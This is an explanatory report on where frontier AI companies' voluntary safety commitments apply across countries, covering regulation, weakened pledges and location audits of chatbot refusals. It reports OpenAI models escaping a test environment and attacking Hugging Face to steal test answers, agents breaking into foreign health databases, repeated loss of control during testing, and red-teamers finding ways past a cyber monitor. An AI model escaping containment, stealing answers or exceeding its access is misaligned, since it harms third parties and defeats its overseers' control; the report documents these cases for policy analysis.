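# Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments in countries without an active regulator

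## What have AI companies promised, and in which countries do the promises apply?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that train AI models at or near the most capable level. People in most countries use their models through chat apps, social media or software that other firms have built on them. Since 2023 these developers have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, to put safeguards against harm on them (such as refusals, filters, age checks and account bans) and to respond when something goes wrong. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, meaning no law obliges the company to make or keep them. The European Union, California and a handful of other jurisdictions now have authorities that can check at least some of these practices, but most countries have no such authority.

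The wording of companies' promises partly determines whether users in countries without an active regulator get the same protection as users elsewhere. A promise can apply to a model, a product, a government or a place, and which of these it covers matters a lot to users outside the places named.

### The commitments and their wording

In July 2023 seven companies agreed on eight commitments with the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Another eight companies followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The signatories promised that before all major public releases, testers would attack the model to find out how it misbehaves, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised public reports on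 what their models can and cannot do, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and watermarks or similar marks on AI-generated audio and images.

The stated purpose of the commitments was to safeguard American society, the American economy and US national security, but the duties themselves are not limited to the United States. Where they mention particular models, they cover any generative model more powerful than the best available in mid-2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Today's flagship models are well above that threshold, though a small, cheap model might not be. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, but the text does not specify which country's regulations. It most naturally means American law, since the same page mentions future bipartisan legislation. If it also includes other countries' laws, a European law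 could end a promise on which a user in Peru still relies.

Ten months later the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each signatory agreed to publish a frontier safety framework containing its own rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full wording under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the extreme case, signatories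 commit not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds fixed in advance. "At all" allows no exceptions for particular countries, so a company could not comply by withholding a dangerous model from Europe and selling it elsewhere.

The Seoul wording on governments is much narrower. Signatories should take input on their thresholds from trusted actors, including their "home governments", and should give those actors details that are too sensitive to publish. The commitments define a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. None of the sixteen original signatories has its headquarters in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. A ministry in Kenya or Bangladesh might still qualify as a trusted actor, but only if the company decides that it does. The provision that comes closest to covering local conditions is that companies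 should consider, in their risk assessments, the context in which they deploy a model.

The companies' own frameworks follow the same pattern. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff assess a new frontier model's critical capabilities before its first external deployment. A later version needs a fresh assessment only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. Users everywhere benefit from the initial assessment, but nothing in the framework obliges Google to repeat it when the model is released in a new country or exposed to a new language, a new kind of fraud or an election. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google aims to inform "appropriate government authorities", which it does not name.

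Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, and does not mention where they are deployed. Anthropic handles legal duties that go beyond the policy in separate documents, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published because California law requires such a document.

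OpenAI has divided its rules in a similar way. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* exists to meet legal requirements and is the clearest of these texts about where it applies. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC, a US company, responsible for compliance with California's law for covered models in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance in the EU, but it names no entity responsible for the rest of the world.

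OpenAI's handling of incidents shows the same split. Staff investigate and contain incidents under one internal plan in every country. They then decide whether "applicable laws" require a report to an authority, and whether any other outreach is advisable, including under voluntary commitments. In a country without such a law, no report is legally required and any outreach is at OpenAI's discretion.

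These frameworks also cover only the most serious risks. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. (The dollar threshold is arguably harder to reach in countries where property is cheap, because the same physical destruction costs less there.) A fake nude of a schoolgirl, a loan scam or a chatbot that encourages self-harm falls far below these thresholds. Companies address such harms through usage policies and product rules, and the frameworks don't limit how those policies and rules may vary between countries.

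Only the most recent set of commitments addresses unequal performance. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen developers agreed in New Delhi in February 2026 to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures.

Where a promise applies depends on what it covers. Promises to test a model before release, and not to deploy one that is too dangerous, cover the model itself and so apply in every country. Watermarking promises cover particular products. Companies promise to share sensitive results with governments, chiefly their own, and legal responsibility is tied to a place. In these documents, no company promises equal protection across countries or reserves a right to protect some countries less. The broadest language is in statements of purpose. Google, for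 instance, calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good", which is perhaps a reason to expect equal treatment, but nobody could hold the company to it.

### Where the law binds, late in 2026

The strongest authority is the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). An amending law, in force since July 27 (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026), gave the office sole supervision of AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). New bans on systems designed to generate realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material followed on December 2, the National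 Law Review reported.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the EU AI Act, which lawyers often describe as global in reach, binds companies anywhere that place AI on the EU market or whose systems' outputs people use within the EU. Without one of these links to the EU, the Act does not apply. A user in Ghana may benefit from tests that a company runs to comply with the Act, but the EU's AI Office is not responsible for protecting her.

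According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework of its own design, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its framework. A voluntary promise thus becomes enforceable once the company has written it into the framework. Developers must also report "any critical safety incident" involving their frontier models, and the passage that Kodama and Chen quote sets no geographic limit. Read literally, that passage would require a developer to notify the California Office of Emergency Services if a model escaped its operators' control and someone in Manila died as a result. The statute does not require the developer to tell anyone in the Philippines.

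The fullest survey for most other countries is *AI legislation*, an early 2026 comparison of 178 countries by the consumer technology site Comparitech.

| Jurisdiction | Rules | What the authority can demand or do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act duties for general-purpose models; a Code of Practice that most large developers have signed, though not Meta | Documents, access to models for evaluation, corrective measures; reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days under the Code; fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Wilson Sonsini; Kodama and Chen |
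| California | SB 53 | A published framework; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours where someone faces imminent death or serious injury; regular summaries of risks from internal use; fines up to $1 million per violation | Kodama and Chen |
| New York | RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | A more detailed framework than California's; incident reports within 72 hours | Kodama and Chen |
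| South Korea | AI act passed in December 2024 | Labels on deepfakes; suspension of a service that threatens safety; fines of little more than $20,000 | Comparitech |
| Vietnam | AI law in effect from March 1, 2026, replacing rules from the start of the year | Duties graded by risk; penalties for non-compliance | Comparitech |
| Kazakhstan | AI law in force since January 2026 | Labels on AI-made media; bans on social scoring and on exploiting vulnerable people | Comparitech |
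| China | Rules on generative AI and synthetic content | Controls aimed mainly at AI-made content | Comparitech |

The table lists very different kinds of powers. An official in Brussels can demand access to the model itself. A South Korean minister can shut a service down, which is a severe threat. But the South Korean fine is trivial for a company of this size and gives a developer little guidance on how much care to take day to day.

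When Comparitech published its survey, 33 countries had comprehensive AI legislation, 27 of them in the EU. Another 145 had no comprehensive law. Of those, 47 were working on one and 98 didn't even have a draft. The survey counts the United States among the 145 because it had no federal AI law, although California regulates several of the largest developers. The survey also gives a country a point for creating a regulatory body, even if that body has never opened an inquiry.

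### How a regulator can be missing

A low-enforcement country is one with no binding AI rules, or with rules that no authority has the staff, access or power to enforce. The term covers three different situations.

In the simplest case, a country has no statute that mentions AI models, so an official who wants to see a safety evaluation (a test of what harmful things a model can do or will do) has no legal basis to ask for one. The state may still be able to act against the product through data protection law, criminal law or a communications ministry's power to block a website. But these older powers rarely let officials see what is happening inside the company before something goes wrong.

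Other countries have a law but lack the capacity to enforce it. El Salvador may be an example. It has a national AI agency and a national law, but Comparitech could not establish whether the agency had issued the technical criteria that were supposed to govern facial recognition cameras already in use. A regulator with a few lawyers and no engineers may have no means of disputing a 200-page model report.

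Some authorities have competent staff and a clear mandate but struggle to get access to developers and their records. The developer has no office or subsidiary in the country on which to serve an order, and its logs and model weights are held abroad. European authorities can question OpenAI's Irish company. The Seoul commitments would not give authorities elsewhere similar access, since they direct confidential information mainly to home governments. Hiring more inspectors would not solve this problem, but requiring developers to appoint a local representative might, at least in a market the company does not want to leave.

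Enforcement therefore varies in degree, even between subjects within one country. Comparitech found legislation on deepfakes in 35 of the 178 countries it covered, and a comprehensive AI law in 33. A government may be well equipped to prosecute someone who makes a sexual deepfake but have no authority over the model used to make it.

### Three questions, and what might explain a difference

"Are the safeguards the same?" is really three questions, and evidence on one of them often gets used to answer another.

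A company can treat countries differently in its policy, its protection of users and its response to harm. Policy is equal if the same written rules, settings and product features apply to a user in Accra as to a user in Dublin. Published terms, launch records and location audits (tests that send identical requests from several countries and compare the replies) can show whether they do. Protection is equal if the policy works equally well for both users. A filter that blocks instructions for self-harm in English but misses them in Hausa protects English speakers better, even though the policy is the same. Response is equal if the company acts as fast and as fully in one country as in another when a product causes harm. The evidence for this includes dates, who received an answer and what the company changed. A company could honestly report one global policy and still do badly on protection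 and response.

The starting assumption should probably be that a company's policies are the same in countries with and without an active regulator. Running one model with one set of rules is cheaper than maintaining many versions, and a company may give all users a safeguard it built for the strictest regulator. If a difference is found, the absence of a regulator is only one possible cause.

If companies instead protect people where an authority can punish them, protection should vary by country and over time. An English speaker in Ghana would get less protection than an English speaker in Ireland, while people in Malta would get as much as people in Germany, even though Malta's population is only about half a million. These gaps would open or close around the day a law takes effect or a regulator opens a case, and they would be widest on matters the law covers, such as incident reports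 or bans on particular imagery.

If language and technical capacity cause the gaps, the user's country should make no difference. A Swahili speaker in Berlin would meet the same weak filter as one in Mombasa, and an English speaker in Ghana would be no worse off than one elsewhere. The gaps should narrow as models and training data improve, without a sudden change when a law takes effect.

Companies may instead spend money in the countries where they earn it. Large or wealthy markets would then get early launches, local staff and quick answers whether or not they have an AI law, and Malta, a small market, would do worse than its legal position suggests. In a valuable market, bad publicity could put pressure on companies even without a regulator.

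These causes are partly linked. A filter may be weak in Hausa because few good training examples exist. A company can pay people to write more, but whether it does may depend on how commercially valuable Hausa speakers are to it or on who might fine it. Evidence that a gap varies with language would therefore show how the gap arises, but not why it persists.

Comparing Germany with Ethiopia does little to show whether law, language or revenue explains a difference in safeguards, because the two countries differ in all three. Pairs that share a language but differ in law, such as Ireland and Ghana, Portugal and Mozambique, or France and Senegal, are more useful, though one market in each pair is still far richer than the other. The clearest evidence would be a safeguard that changes in one country the week a law takes effect there but stays the same in the other.

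## How well are the promises kept where someone is watching?

A weak safeguard in Ghana is evidence of unequal treatment only if the same company does better somewhere else. The baseline for comparison is how well developers keep their promises in the United States and Europe, where academics, nonprofits, journalists and now a few authorities check on them. Outsiders can confirm roughly half of what companies promised there, and several companies have since weakened some of their most important pledges.

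### What companies can document

The fullest count of kept promises covers those made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They used only what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024, and left out press reports and leaks. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

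Wang and colleagues report that the 16 companies they scored averaged 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The overall average understates how well the largest developers did, since the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. xAI, which makes Grok, was not scored.

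Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. The average here was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9% instead, but that can't be right. With eleven companies on zero and none meeting more than two of the three indicators, the average could not exceed 21%.)

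A zero means that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept its promise, though the company may still protect its weights. Companies also have a better excuse for silence on security than on their other commitments, because detailed descriptions of their defenses help attackers. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish much, so a company could keep most of its promises and still score badly.

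The method can also overstate a company's compliance. A published policy earns a point whether or not staff follow it, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no images or audio pass the watermarking test automatically, which raises the average to 92%. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84%.

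The bigger limitation for comparing countries is that none of the 30 indicators covers where a practice applies. A company could in principle score 100% with safeguards that work only for Americans. The indicator on sharing information with governments comes closest to testing this. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed it, both through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

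### Pledges that companies weakened

The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes xAI and Chinese and European developers. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades can't be compared with the 52% to see whether companies have improved. Wang and colleagues measured companies against their own promises, whereas the institute's reviewers decided for themselves what was adequate and how to weight the criteria. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out, the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. Four companies, including all three that failed, did not answer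 the institute's survey, which may partly explain their low marks. Mistral objected that the index penalises models with openly downloadable weights, whose users can add their own safety controls.

The index's finding on broken or weakened pledges depends less on the reviewers' judgment, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

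Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed it to pause if a model reached a given level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such changes, recounts this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. One could argue that a weaker promise the company means to keep is better than a strong one that tempts staff to misread their own tests. But the Seoul promise not to release a model that is too dangerous, which covers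 users in every country, drew much of its force from the pause pledges.

xAI kept its rule and found a way around it. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the threshold did not apply to a model meant for coding.

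### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of whether a legal duty makes companies follow their own rules more carefully came in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code, and for the first time classed a launch as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project then accused the company of violating the framework and therefore California's SB 53, which had taken effect in January.

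*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both positions. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for a model with High cyber capability, to stop it from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that the model had not shown such autonomy. It said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

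Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own technical report on the launch. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) concedes that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal use of a High model requires the safeguards. It also concedes that OpenAI monitors internal use after the fact, which would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that such use would require. If the Midas Project has read the rule correctly, OpenAI has more or less admitted the breach.

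OpenAI's staff may always have intended this reading, but it depends on a claim about autonomy that the company could not test well. It had no robust evaluation of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. It took the opposite approach on cybersecurity, treating the model as High because it could not rule the capability out. The system card also reports that testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. This may not be the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant, but it makes a confident denial harder to accept.

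Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose and change its own plan, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The argument reopened in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke out of a closed test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, to steal the answers to a test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts thought the models had now reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate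 safeguards. It did not address that point, but promised a technical report. The attack can't show that the February model had long-range autonomy, since different models carried it out. But OpenAI could hardly use the same defence for the July models, which had worked unsupervised for days.

In November the California Attorney General's Office announced that it was suing OpenAI (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that its agents also broke into other systems, including foreign government databases of health information. A court has yet to decide these allegations. The caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53, although the unfair competition law lets the state rely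 on breaches of other statutes.

The office says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The office got this number during an investigation in which it used subpoenas, and a researcher who scores published documents could not have found it. The office says OpenAI is still withholding details of the incidents.

### The case that people elsewhere are protected anyway

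None of this shows that a user in Kampala is worse off than one in San Francisco. There is a good argument that she isn't, at least for the most dangerous capabilities, because a developer usually trains one model at great expense and offers it in many countries. If testers find that the model can help someone break into a power station, that finding applies in every country where the model is offered.

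GPT-5.3-Codex is a good example, since OpenAI describes its tests and safeguards for the model as a whole. The company trained it to refuse destructive attacks on other people's systems, added an automated monitor that checks cyber-related prompts and replies, and set up warnings and bans for accounts. Hired attackers then spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat the monitor. They found six methods that worked on every example in a test set, and 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. The UK AI Security Institute found a method of its own in about ten hours.

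A single global model makes protection more equal across countries, but doesn't ensure that it is good. When OpenAI fixes a weakness that a British institute has found, Ugandan users benefit without their government having spent anything, but they also share the weaknesses that remain. OpenAI judged that the six methods were no reason to delay the launch, given its other layers of protection, and said it would address them later.

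Developers also have a self-interested reason to apply the same safeguards everywhere. Someone in a country without a regulator can use a model to attack a bank in New York, so a developer that relaxed its cyber safeguards in that country would endanger people at home and risk trouble with its own government. This reason is much weaker for harms that stay local, such as a loan scam in Hausa.

The argument also assumes that the company has tested the model it is actually serving. In February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports that when Google was asked for new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had run further tests, which it had not published at launch. A week after the Deep Think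 update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher takes as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. If so, people everywhere spent a week using a model whose published tests were for its predecessor.

Openly downloadable models are another exception. A downloaded model retains its training but not the monitor on the developer's servers. Whoever installs the model decides whether to add a monitor, and in a low-enforcement country no authority will check.

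### Does strict law in one market raise the standard everywhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread through companies' choices. A manufacturer that must meet a strict standard to sell in Europe, a market too valuable to give up, will often build all its products to that standard because making separate versions costs more. The effect is weaker when separate versions are easy to make. Training a second frontier model for countries without rules would be extremely expensive, while switching off an image feature for users in one country takes a line or two of configuration. Strict laws should therefore spread more readily when they concern the model than when they concern the product built around it.

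Some evidence suggests that the first half is happening. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines in the US and EU approached. xAI, which had promised a framework under the Seoul commitments, missed its own deadline by six months and published a complete version in August 2025. According to Nolan, the EU began to require such policies that month. This pattern is consistent with a Brussels effect, but the timing may be a coincidence, and the companies had already promised frameworks voluntarily.

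It is less clear how much the fuller frameworks protect anyone. The institute's reviewers complained that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Mistral, the only EU company in the index, came last. This counts against the expectation that European law produces careful companies, although the reviewers stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could enforce these duties.

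Anthropic's response to SB 53 is a more serious problem for the theory. The company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In that case the law made a modest set of promises enforceable and left the ambitious ones voluntary. Ghana may well get the same low legal minimum as California.

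Whether a duty helps people abroad depends on whether a company can comply with it for local users alone. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover how the developer secures unreleased weights and governs its internal use of models, according to the National Law Review. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that staff who manage critical safety incidents are protected from retaliation if they report substantial dangers to the authorities. Users may be able to sue under SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). The table lists these alongside the main EU powers.

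| Duty | Can a company comply for local users only? | What someone in a low-enforcement country gains |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework (EU, California) | Hardly, where the framework covers the model itself | The same tests and thresholds, if she uses the same model |
| Secure unreleased weights and control internal use (California) | No | Less danger from stolen models and from accidents during testing |
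| Protect safety staff who report dangers (California) | No | A warning may stop a release in every country |
| Report critical safety incidents (California) | The report goes to a state office | Any fix to the model, but no warning to her or her government |
| Correct a model when the European Commission demands it (EU) | Sometimes | A retrained model reaches her; a withdrawal from the EU market does not |
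| Keep systems designed to make realistic intimate imagery off the market (EU) | Yes, by geoblocking | Nothing, unless the company applies the ban everywhere |
| Follow the rules for companion chatbots (California) | Probably, by changing the product for Californian accounts | Whatever the company chooses to extend to her |

California's control over internal testing probably protects foreigners more than it first appears to. If the attorney general's allegations are right, OpenAI's experiments compromised a foreign government's health databases, and people with records in them could have been affected without ever using an OpenAI product. An order requiring the company to contain its experiments would protect those people as much as it would protect Californians.

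The last two rows cover harms that ordinary users are more likely to experience. For these harms, a company can use the same model everywhere but vary the filters, age checks and features by country.

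## Does the same model refuse the same requests in every country?

The same model could refuse different requests in different countries if its filters or settings vary. Researchers check for this with location audits, which compare refusal rates (the share of requests the model declines) across countries. One team reported large differences, but a later, smaller audit detected none.

### How a user's country can affect a reply

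The bluntest way to vary refusals by country is geoblocking, which means switching off a service or feature according to the user's country, usually identified from their internet address. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested whether eight commercial models could be used from each of twelve countries. All eight worked in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey and the United States. Only DeepSeek worked in Cuba and Iran. DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2 worked in Russia, and DeepSeek and two Gemini models worked in China. Where a model was unavailable, the developers were doing the blocking rather than local censors, because the connection went through and the developer's server returned a message that it did not serve the country.

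The company hosting a model can add a filter that reads the request or the reply and can substitute a refusal. It could switch this filter on in some countries only. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels and colleagues found that Gemini, accessed through its user interface, refused more often overall than most other models, and they attributed this to its safety filters.

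Lipphardt and colleagues saw signs of a similar layer when they compared DeepSeek's official service with a copy of the same model that they ran on their own servers. They counted a reply as moderated if the model refused outright (hard moderation) or was evasive, partial or heavily qualified (soft moderation). On statements about religion in China, the official service moderated 41.4% of its replies and the copy about 24%. Across all topics the gap was much smaller, at 26.8% against 23.2% for soft moderation, and the paper's abstract reverses the comparison. Extra filtering by DeepSeek is a likely explanation, though different settings could contribute. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) points out that a company offering a model online may add filters or instructions that its customers can't see.

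A chat app can also tell the model where the user is. With each message, the app sends a system prompt, standing instructions that users don't normally see. *Here are the common elements across system prompts from major LLM chatbots* quotes a line from one of Claude's, "User location: NL", followed by advice to use the information naturally. In 2024 the software developer Simon Willison reported that another user had got ChatGPT to reveal an internet address, apparently from its system prompt. OpenAI says in its *EU privacy policy* that it works out a user's general area from the user's internet address, partly "to provide more accurate responses". That doesn't prove the location reaches the model, and outsiders can't easily check. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), OpenAI, Google and Meta publish no system prompts for their frontier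 systems. xAI publishes Grok's, and Anthropic publishes some of Claude's.

Putting a location in the prompt changes what models write. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) told five models the user's country, then made requests unrelated to place, such as asking for a metaphor about time. Without a stated country, the models almost never mentioned one. When a short user profile named the country, between 9% and 22% of replies referred to it, depending on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 16%, but it fell to 3.8% when the country was in the system prompt instead.

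Col and Chan counted references to places, not refusals, and there is less evidence on refusals. Lipphardt and colleagues ran one model, Qwen 2.5, on their own servers, gave it the user's location, and found no significant change in how often it moderated its replies. An older experiment, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), found a large drop in performance when the user came from Iran. It also found that Claude withheld information more often from users with less education. So a model's responses can change with information about the user, but nobody has shown that models drop a safeguard when given the user's country.

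A country's laws can also affect the model itself. Models learn from text that people wrote under those laws, and from guidelines and raters that may treat some governments as too risky to criticise. This effect depends on which country the request is about, regardless of where the user is. Someone in Australia who asks for a joke about the Thai king could get the same refusal as someone in Bangkok.

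OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lets localization override the binding rules in the company's own products only where the law requires it. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI promised that if it omits content for legal reasons, each affected reply will tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The United Arab Emirates may be an early test of these policies. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports that OpenAI plans to tailor the global version of ChatGPT there wherever Emirati law prohibits certain content.

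These rules allow extra restrictions where a country's laws require them, but they don't let OpenAI relax a safeguard just because no local law requires it. OpenAI's ban on helping with violence, weapons of mass destruction or mass surveillance covers every deployment. On paper, then, a user in a country with little enforcement should get the standard refusals, and a user in a country with strict speech laws may get extra ones.

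### 700,000 replies from twelve countries

Lipphardt and colleagues ran by far the larger of the two audits. They assembled 1,118 sensitive statements and questions on politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and generally dangerous topics, translated them into 13 languages and had native speakers check the translations. They collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models. For the commercial models, they used VPNs, which route traffic through a computer elsewhere, to make their requests appear to come from each country.

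The study tested location less broadly than the description "15 models from 12 locations" suggests. Seven of the models ran only on the team's own servers, where the user's country can't affect the response. The other eight, all commercial, received requests from different countries, but only DeepSeek answered from all 12 locations.

A bigger problem with the headline result is that its example compares languages, not locations. The abstract reports relative differences of up to 60% across locations, but illustrates them with soft moderation in 14.3% of "German contexts" and 24.9% of "Zulu contexts". These figures are averaged over all the locations, so a Zulu prompt sent from Berlin counts toward the Zulu figure. (The pair doesn't produce 60% either. The Zulu figure is 74% higher than the German one, and the German figure is 43% lower than the Zulu one.) Including outright refusals also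 narrows the gap, because German prompts drew more of them than prompts in any other language. The combined totals are 27.6% for German and 33.8% for Zulu.

The study does contain results about places. Requests from Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, 33.0% against a global average of 29.8%, and the researchers suggest that regulation, culture or infrastructure might explain it. A simpler explanation is that Russia had a different set of models. Suppose that three models behave identically in every country, and that one of them is unavailable in Country Y:

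| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38% | 38% |
| Model B | 30% | 30% |
| Model C | 20% | Unavailable |
| Average | 29% | 34% |

Country Y's average is five points higher, although no model behaves differently there. Something similar happened in Russia. GPT-4.1, which had the lowest moderation rate in the study at 20.6%, was unavailable there, as were the other OpenAI models and both of Google's. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest rate at 38.4%, was available. DeepSeek's hard and soft moderation rates add up to about 30%. If Grok 2's rate was also about 30%, the three models available in Russia would average 33.0% even if location had no effect. The study's significance tests can show that a difference is too large to be chance, but not what caused it.

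People in Russia may well have encountered more moderation than people in Brazil, largely because the more permissive companies had blocked access from Russia. Which models people can access matters a great deal because models differ so much. On statements about sexuality in Germany, Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54.4% of its replies and GPT-4.1 moderated 6.9%. Users in Cuba and Iran were left with DeepSeek, the online model that made the most factual errors. Two AI judges agreed that 6.4% of its replies contained a factual error, compared with 1.9% for GPT-4.1.

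Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics over 50% of the time when the requests came from India, about 35% when they came from Germany and about 29% when they came from Brazil. This compares one model with itself, which avoids the problem of the missing models. The researchers used every language in every country, so language shouldn't explain the gap either.

The 21-point difference is still open to doubt. The team sent each request once, and a chatbot may refuse a request on one attempt and accept it on the next. That variation alone probably can't explain the difference, because it should mostly average out over roughly 240 replies per country (about 20 statements in a dozen languages). But replies to translations of the same statement tend to be similar, so the 240 replies provide much less information than replies to 240 different statements would.

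The choice of statements is a more serious weakness. Ten of the 20 were the same everywhere. A program drew the rest at random from the other 46 statements about German politics, so the statements sent to Gemini from India and from Brazil may have partly differed. If Gemini moderated 29% of its replies to the ten fixed statements in both countries, it would have had to moderate about 71% of its replies to India's other ten to produce the reported gap. Such a draw would be unlikely, but the researchers chose this example from about 350 combinations of model and topic, and the most striking of so many comparisons will usually exaggerate the underlying difference.

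Timing and the VPNs could also have contributed to the Gemini result. The team collected its data over about three months, and Google could have changed the preview version of Gemini during that time. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (2026) found that 61% of the websites it compared behaved differently over a VPN in at least one of five countries. The Gemini result is a good reason to repeat the test, but it doesn't establish that Google treated Indian users differently. Lipphardt and colleagues published the replies they collected, so anyone could start by comparing only the ten fixed statements.

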